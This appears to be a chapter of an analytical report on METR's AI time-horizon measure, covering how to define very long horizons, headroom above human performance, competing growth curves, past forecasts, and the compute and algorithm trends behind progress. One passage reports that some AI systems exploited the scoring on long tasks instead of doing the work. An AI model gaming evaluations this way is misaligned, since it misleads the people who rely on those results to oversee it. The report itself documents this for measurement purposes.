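METR measures a task by how long one person takes to complete it. This measure is clear for a two-day task, because METR can pay somebody to do it. In another study, METR assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour. At that rate, one attempt would cost about $25,000 for a month-long task, $300,000 for a year-long task, and $12 million for an 80,000-hour task, which would take forty years. METR would often have to pay for several attempts, since about half of those at the longer tasks in the original suite failed.

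Defining a very long time horizon is a bigger difficulty than cost. Kwa points out that the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. He says a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with as much guidance from a manager as an employee gets, or that it can do the employee's whole job with no guidance. METR had no tasks in which the system goes back and forth with a person, so Kwa thinks there is no right choice between the two. Different collections of very long tasks could give quite different trends.

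The 80,000 hours could also belong to a team. Forty people working for a year put in as many hours as one person does in forty years, but they do a different kind of task. They can divide up only the parts that don't depend on each other, and they spend some of their time keeping one another informed. One person doesn't have to coordinate with anyone but takes decades to finish, and learns so much that the last ten years of work bear little resemblance to the first ten. If team hours count, a "career-long horizon" is about a year's output from a medium-sized department, which many companies already buy. Otherwise, it is a project that hardly anyone has completed alone.

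METR's method defines a task's human time as the average over successful attempts, so it gives no value for a task that no one has done. An expert can guess how long the task would take, but no one can check the guess against a real attempt. The same is true of any task longer than a career, since no single person could finish it.

People do not have a horizon the way AI systems do. A good programmer with more time can usually get further on a hard task, while an AI system beyond its horizon tends to get stuck however long it runs. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to skills such as remembering, planning and breaking a large project into stages, which work on tasks of any length. By METR's formal definition, the people in its experiments had a horizon of only about an hour, because many gave up on long tasks. The AI Futures Project reasonably takes this as a sign that people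 won't spend months on artificial tasks for modest pay. Because people have no comparable horizon, the graph has no human level for the trend line to cross.

Forecasters have had to guess which horizon would matter. One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought that AI would need a horizon of about six weeks on average to match human coders, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. The ends of that interval are eight doublings apart, which is over two years at the fastest rate in the table and more than four and a half at the slowest. The group's own forecaster, Eli Lifland, gave a range that went up to 1,200 years, because he thought that METR's tasks might be so much easier than real ones that a horizon of 1,200 years on the tests could correspond to a few months in practice.

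Even twelve hundred working years, or 2.4 million hours, is only about five doublings beyond a working life. An exponential trend would get there in June 2031 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in April 2036 if it doubles every 7 months. At that point a forecaster is using the horizon as an index score, even though it is still expressed in years. Kwa finds it plausible that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length. A curve that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so this is a reason to expect some other curve.

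The unit is well defined up to about two days, a range in which people have been timed on at least some of the tasks. A month can still be understood as a new employee's first project, although METR has not defined it precisely. Beyond a month, the number depends on unsettled conventions about managers and colleagues, and beyond the length of a career, no human measurement could support it even in principle.

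Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the trouble starts much earlier. He argues that to say whether AI is improving exponentially, we need a scale on which each extra unit always means the same increase in capability, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability, so the measured curve can distort the real one. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this distortion. Lewis's argument doesn't change the dates on which a line crosses a number in the table, but it undermines statements such as "the AI of 2029 will be as far beyond today's as today's is beyond GPT-2's successors", which assume that equal distances up the chart are equal gains in ability.

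METR has tried a unit that avoids some of these problems. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the two oldest made no real progress. Spending can be added up across a team regardless of how many people worked or for how long, so the unit can also measure projects that would take one person longer than a career. However, it requires a task on which progress comes in small, measurable steps,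 and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

### How much room there is above the best people

A longer horizon means that a system completes longer tasks to a passing standard. How far a system could surpass the best human performance depends instead on the task's headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible.

Chess has a lot of it. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, a rating based on results. If one player's rating is D points below the opponent's, that player's expected share of the points is

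1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The best human chess player is rated about 2840, and the best programs about 3700. With that 860-point gap, the human can expect to score 0.7%, or roughly one draw in seventy games. Ratings for programs come mostly from games against other programs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but nobody doubts that the program would win. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had an estimated rating of about 2850, so chess programs have improved by about 850 points since passing the best human.

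There is no obvious reason for a trend driven by computing power and better algorithms to slow when it reaches the human level. Human ability is limited by the size of the skull, the energy a body can spare and the number of years a person has to learn. None of these limits applies to a computer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible game play or engineering were exactly what people can achieve within them.

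Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules decide who won. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, the technique behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, also works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. A system that has to learn such work from human examples may well improve more slowly as it nears the level of those examples. A better training method could remove that limit, but other limits come from the tasks themselves.

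Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so if experts score 90%, a machine can beat them by at most ten points. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine in ten mistakes, which may matter a great deal in use, but it looks like a small step on a chart of scores. Some tests have a ceiling below 100% because their answer keys contain errors. Kwa notes that if the best models stop at 98% for this reason, METR's method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

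In forecasting, chance sets the limit. A common penalty for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Skill can reduce the first term to zero, but not the second. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still has an expected penalty of 0.21.

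People disagree about how much of the uncertainty in world events is of this second kind. Daniel Reeves makes the pessimistic case. He co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets only 3 to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models on sports and film revenues. If markets can hardly beat a simple model, there may be little left to know. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* responds that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, with salary caps and drafts that even out the teams. In sport, the markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose questions are mostly about geopolitics.

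The essay then uses an analogy to estimate a ceiling on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100.

- If the best AI improves on people by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on the best team by as much as that team improved on earlier professionals, it reaches 65.
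- If people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess, it reaches about 85. The essay measures the distance in chess by handicap. The best programs can now give a top human a start of 2.4 pawns, which it rounds up to three.

If a market gives 50% to an event that will in fact happen, these three ceilings correspond to forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62%. The estimates are loose, and some of the essay's conversions are, by its own account, guesswork made with the help of AI. But they show that a forecaster could be far better than any human by the standards of the field and still be only a few percentage points closer to the truth on a typical question.

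The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster knows. A coin that has already landed is uncertain only to those who haven't looked. The essay suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may contain little real chance, so that somebody who understood both AI and economics well enough could answer it with near certainty. The essay's author puts about 70% on AI forecasters pulling far ahead of the best people. (How they have done so far in contests against people is a matter for a later section.)

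Computational hardness also limits performance. For some problems, the only known methods take twice as long each time the problem grows by one unit, as when a planner looking for the best possible schedule adds one more delivery. A million times as much computing power then allows only about twenty more deliveries, since twenty doublings make about a million. A better method might avoid this, but mathematicians suspect that many such problems have no fast method. There may also be little to gain, since an experienced dispatcher's schedule might already be within 2% of the best one.

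Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of unsolved research problems gathered from working mathematicians. The human score on such a set starts at zero by definition, because a problem that somebody has solved is no longer open. A machine that solves one has done something no person had done, but we can't tell by how much it surpassed people, because the best specialists may have tried for years or nobody may have spent more than an afternoon on the problem.

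People have certainly tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A passing mention in a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, which number theorists need to confirm. Even if the proof holds up, it could not be plotted on METR's chart, because more than 150 years of failed attempts show that the problem is very hard but not how many hours a person would have needed to solve it. Claude and Alpoge would also share the credit.

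Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. If a medical project needs one year of human work and a five-year trial, a machine that did all the work instantly would shorten the project from six years to five. It could save more time by choosing trials more wisely, running several at once or replacing some with simulations, and the saving would be large if it needed two trials instead of ten. But it would still have to wait for results from the remaining trials. METR's horizon excludes this waiting because it measures only hours of labour. A system could therefore have a horizon as long as a working life and still need five years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

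## Whether growth is steady, levelling off or accelerating

All the dates calculated so far depend on the doubling time staying the same. Machines will reach a given horizon later or never if the doubling time is getting longer, and sooner if it is getting shorter. Forecasters have fitted curves of all three kinds to METR's data, and the data do not yet show which is right.

### Three curves that start out alike

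On the exponential curve used so far, with a starting horizon of h₀ and a doubling time of d months, the horizon after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d).

A logistic curve starts in the same way but flattens as it approaches a ceiling, L:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

Here k sets the speed of growth, and m is the midpoint, the date when the horizon reaches half of L. The number of hours the horizon gains each month rises until the midpoint and falls afterward, so the midpoint is an inflection point.

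Superexponential growth has no single formula, because doubling times can shrink in many ways. In the simplest version, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed fraction a, which gives

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − a × t/d)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, so h grows without limit as the first bracket approaches zero.

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential. The term e^(−k(t − m)) is then so large that adding 1 to it makes little difference, so the formula is close to L × e^(k(t − m)), which doubles at a constant rate. If a logistic curve begins by doubling every four months, it is 3% below the exponential curve it started on when it is 20 months from the midpoint, 11% below a year before the midpoint, and 50% below at the midpoint. METR's 95% intervals often reach down to half the estimate, so a single measurement might not be enough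 to tell the curves apart even at the midpoint. The logistic curve can at most double after that, while the exponential curve keeps doubling every four months.

A lengthening doubling time is an earlier sign of levelling off. On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens continuously and has doubled by the midpoint, from four months to eight in this example. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, which counts against a single logistic curve for the whole period. But a new, faster logistic curve could have begun around then, and it would look exponential until it approached its ceiling.

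### When every doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, just as infinitely many steps fit into a metre if each step covers half the remaining distance. As before, the table starts from 16 hours in mid-April 2026. The first doubling takes 4 months in every row.

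| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Working month | Working year | Working life | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | April 2027 | January 2028 | September 2028 | August 2029 |
| 5% shorter | May 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 | December 2032 |
| The same | May 2027 | August 2028 | May 2030 | Never |
| 10% longer | July 2027 | June 2029 | September 2033 | Never |

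The date in the last column depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink, not on how capable the model is at the start. A model that started with a horizon of one second instead of 16 hours would also reach an infinite horizon in August 2029, which should make us suspicious of the date.

An infinite 50% horizon means that a system's success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks are, not that the system is infinitely clever or fast. For example, a system that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, but it would still fail 40% of the time and would have no 80% horizon.

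Real machines cannot follow the formula all the way to its limit, though. The doubling time in the first row is always a tenth of the time remaining, so with one month to go, the horizon would have to double every three days. Companies cannot train and test new models that quickly, so the pattern would have to break down before August 2029, but we can't use the formula to predict when.

### Why growth might have to accelerate

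The best argument for a superexponential curve is Kwa's point that an AI with fully general abilities might have an infinite time horizon. For AI to reach an infinite horizon by any definite date, its horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential curve.

The METR staff member who underestimated progress in early 2026 gives a related argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a year-long software project may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. The staff member doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

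Both arguments concern the horizon's eventual length and don't establish when its growth rate would change. The horizon could double at a steady rate for another ten years and then rise sharply. It might also stay finite permanently, since even the people METR tested had a finite horizon by its definition.

How quickly the trend bends matters a great deal in the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) such a system would need. One parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before.

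Kwa objects that there is little data on this parameter, even though changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The table illustrates his point with a simpler model. In all four rows, the horizon reaches a working month between April and July 2027, a spread that an ordinary error in measuring one model's horizon could hide, but the dates for reaching a working life differ by up to five years. Much of the forecast period would be over before measurements could be used to distinguish the rows.

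The forecasters largely accept this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the dependence on the time horizon a huge weakness, partly because people disagree so much about how superexponential its growth should be. In August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

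The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift in August 2026 were only 1.5, it would arrive five months later. The difficulty parameter can change the date much more than that, but the inputs to the uplift method are uncertain. They rest partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, and those estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

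All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. This agreement is weak confirmation because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### A break in the slope or a continuous bend

Recent doubling times are about half the average since 2019. Growth could have shifted once to a new, shorter doubling time that will stay constant, which would appear as a steeper straight line on the logarithmic chart. In that case, the third row of the table would apply. Growth could also be accelerating continuously, in which case the doubling time will keep shrinking.

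If we treat the lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview as exact, METR's record fits both an accelerating curve and a pair of straight lines on a log scale. A curve whose first doubling takes eight months, with each later doubling 5% shorter than the one before, connects GPT-2 to Mythos and passes GPT-4's 5.4 minutes within two months of GPT-4's release. Two straight lines, with a doubling time of seven months until the start of 2024 and four months afterwards, come within half a doubling of all three models. The curve reaches a time horizon as long as a working life in March 2029 and an infinite horizon in August 2032. The straight lines reach a working life in May 2030 and never reach an infinite horizon.

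Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, testing eight kinds of curve on four measures: Epoch AI's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine learning tasks of WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, used it to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

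On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained them for. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

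These results slightly favour a sudden break in the trend over a gradual bend. Several of the bending curves also predicted individual measures well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. It adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

A trend can also accelerate for a while without any of its components accelerating. Todd shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Once Anthropic made up nearly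 all of it, the growth rate would stop rising at tenfold a year. Similarly, if a quickly improving type of model overtakes a slowly improving one on a benchmark, the best score starts rising faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the change to the use of AI in research.

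The comparison period already includes the faster growth that began in 2024, so this would be a second acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, that partly explains why growth in the later years looks fast.

The evidence for this second acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The unreleased models' results are too high for a single jump to explain. But two accelerations in three years could be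 two separate changes in the growth rate or one continuous acceleration, and a few more models won't be enough to tell which.

### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They use METR's results for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had considered a logistic curve and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

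They also propose a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is a model's ability without reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step thinking (zero for models that don't have it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve over time. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The horizon, which combines the two, stays close to METR's exponential line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

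The formula multiplies the contributions of different technologies because one can take over as another flattens, so that their product seems to grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all the factors are growing and the product grows exponentially. Growth slows as each factor flattens, and stops once the last one has. Because growth in such a product can only slow down, the theorem cannot account for the acceleration since 2024. The fitted formula can, because the "1 +" allows reasoning to contribute nothing at first and then a great deal.

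The single logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential curve. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair, since their curves have more parameters and nobody has tested any of them on new data. Measuring errors in minutes also favours their curves, because METR fitted its line to logarithms. In minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes by a tenth counts as much as overstating GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of 400. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on the years from 2019 to 2023.

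Later measurements have refuted the single logistic curve. Its inflection point falls between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5, which had one of 138 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this curve limits the horizon to about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, came close to that at 4 hours 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos at least 16. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a ceiling 55% higher would still be under eight hours.

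According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate, because the systems had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. This inflates the newest and longest time horizons, but correcting for it probably wouldn't turn such a large rise into a plateau.

A few models can also easily make growth appear to level off, as happened with horizons at 80% success. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reported that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Metavert reports that, a few months later, METR estimated the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half for the best public models and three to four hours for the companies' unreleased ones.

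The two-component model is harder to test, because it predicts almost the same horizons as METR's line until July 2026. Both predictions were too low by then. METR's seven-month doubling time, applied from o3's release, gives about six hours in April 2026, less than half the horizon METR measured for Mythos. The model also predicts a plateau, but Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's assessment between July and October 2026, and its index kept rising. The index uses a different scale from the horizon, but the two have moved together closely in the past, so a plateau in one should show up in the other.

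Ge and colleagues expect growth to stop unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is. Companies may have found one in 2026. But forecasters need a date for the plateau, and they can't get one from a model that can be fitted to continued growth by adding another component. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't settle the question either, since none of its eight curves levels off. Growth may still slow, and the best evidence on this comes from the supply of chips, money and ideas that growth depends on.

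### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most recent forecasts that simply extended a trend in measured ability were too low. On 14 January 2026 the METR staff member, starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The staff member then wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast was already much too conservative and that a horizon of over 100 hours by December was now more likely. Todd's later estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models available in November is above the original median but inside the original range. The revised forecast may have been too high, although METR's tasks could not have measured a horizon of 100 hours.

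Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a similar admission. Its author had expected horizons on software engineering (SWE) tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. No one could have predicted this from METR's trend line alone, because it doesn't show how horizons differ between the two kinds of task.

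*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By this measure, a quantity that took twelve months to rise as far as the scenario predicted for eight would have a pace of 67%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up the year 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

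The grade depends on how the forecasters combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. In July 2026 a preliminary update raised the overall figure to 75%, and in August the range was 70 to 90%. The August change is hard to interpret because the forecasters had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation. They name public awareness of AI as their largest numerical error, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI companies' efforts into one national project by mid-2026, which had not happened.

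Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that *AI 2027*'s writers had expected dates later than 2027 when they published it, and that their dates were now "a bit longer still", The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. They released a new model that month that forecast superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update changed little. In it, Eli Lifland wrote that he had been right to set his dates later than the old model's to allow for unforeseen mistakes.

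Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic overturned these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The total speed-up was a factor of 1.9, and METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. By this estimate, the speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which actual progress had trailed all year.

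All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later. One extra data point could change the forecast because the model is so sensitive to how quickly progress is accelerating, which is a version of Kwa's objection.

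Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast looks much too low against METR's central estimate. But at the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 80% of that increase gives a speed-up of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

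## What would have to keep growing

METR's chart plots AI progress against the date, but AI systems improve because companies train them with more computing power, find better algorithms and hire more people to look for those algorithms. If one of these inputs grows more slowly, the line on the chart bends.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published growth rates for most of these inputs. The last column of the table shows the total growth if each rate holds for four more years, roughly until the end of 2030.

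| Input | Growth per year | Growth over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading models | 4.5-fold | 410-fold |
| Spending on compute for research | 3.7-fold | 190-fold |
| Computation per dollar of hardware | 1.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms (pooled estimate) | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |
| Staff at the leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 31-fold |

### Compute and what it costs

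Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, was growing 4.5-fold a year. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the largest training runs would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year (4.5 divided by 1.3) to sustain that pace. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run now would spend about $140 billion on one four years later. It could delay this increase by training for longer or giving one model a larger share of its chips, but only once or twice.

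So far, revenue has grown fast enough to pay for this. As Todd points out, more revenue means more money for compute, which keeps the cycle going. But revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and it can't keep growing that fast until 2030 either. At that rate, companies that together earned $100 billion a year would earn $49 trillion four years later, a large part of the world's economic output. Investors can pay for compute ahead of revenue only while they expect the revenue to come.

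Chips and electricity could run short even if money didn't, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Suppose chips do 1.4 times as much computation per unit of electricity each year as the year before. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a run of the same length would then need 3.2 times as much power each year. After four years, the successor to a 100-megawatt site would draw over 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

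Data is harder to put on the same scale, since its quality matters as much as its quantity. The supply of human-written text is limited. Companies can have models practise on problems instead, but this produces new training material mainly in subjects where a computer can mark the answers.

The most recent evidence on these limits comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR found no sign that training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding covers one company for one year, but the trend has to last about three and a half more years to reach a working life, even at the 4-month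 doubling time.

### Algorithms and the people who find them

A better algorithm lets a company get the same result with less compute. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast this happens. One, based on the prices of openly available models, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold each year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Another is that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. For image recognition it halved every nine months.

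The fourth estimate is far lower, at about 9% a year. It comes from experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. All the other changes together contributed a factor of only 2.6. If that is right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress would fade without continued growth in model size.

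Ideas also get harder to find. Some improvements can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from the training data or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Companies have kept up the pace by adding people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, and headcount at the leading companies as a group grew about 2.4-fold per year. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% per year. If the leading companies recruit mainly from that pool, sustaining their growth for four years would require their share of it to grow nearly 14-fold, which is possible only if they start with less than about 7% of it. They might be able to use AI systems as researchers instead, and much of the present disagreement is about how much of the work those systems can do.

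### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

How much a compute shortage would affect the trend depends on how much of the trend comes from compute. Tadepalli attributes 54% of the growth in METR's time horizon to compute and 46% to algorithms, a split he takes from a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker.

The calculation is short. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so the continuous growth rates of the two add up. Growth of 4.5-fold a year is a continuous rate of ln 4.5, or 1.50, and Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.27. The algorithmic share is therefore

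s = 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46.

The figure assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency lengthens the horizon exactly as much as a tenfold increase in compute, but nobody held compute fixed to measure the effect. It also depends on an algorithmic rate with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61, which puts the share anywhere between 0.31 and 0.71. Tadepalli checks it against the capability index of Ho and colleagues, which gives a share of 0.52, and by putting the 8.4-month halving time into the formula, which gives 0.40. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though the second check uses the same 4.5-fold estimate for compute and so can't reveal an error in it. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "about half", and if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the contributions of efficiency and compute can't be cleanly separated.

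Now suppose that compute starts growing more slowly, at a fraction f of its present continuous rate, while algorithms improve as before. A doubling time of d months becomes

d / (s + (1 − s) × f).

The next table starts from a doubling time of four months. Halving the continuous rate means compute grows 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

| Algorithmic share of progress | Compute grows as before | Growth rate of compute halves | Compute stops growing |
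|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4.0 months | 6.1 months | 12.9 months |
| 0.46 | 4.0 months | 5.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 0.71 | 4.0 months | 4.7 months | 5.6 months |

If the horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working life of 80,000 hours by May 2030. In the middle row, that date would move to April 2031 if the growth rate of compute halved at the start of 2028, and to March 2033 if compute stopped growing altogether. The date for a working month would hardly change, because the trend reaches it in 2027, before the slowdown.

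The last column is probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in larger models, so algorithms would improve more slowly too. AI that did more of the research could speed up algorithmic progress.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

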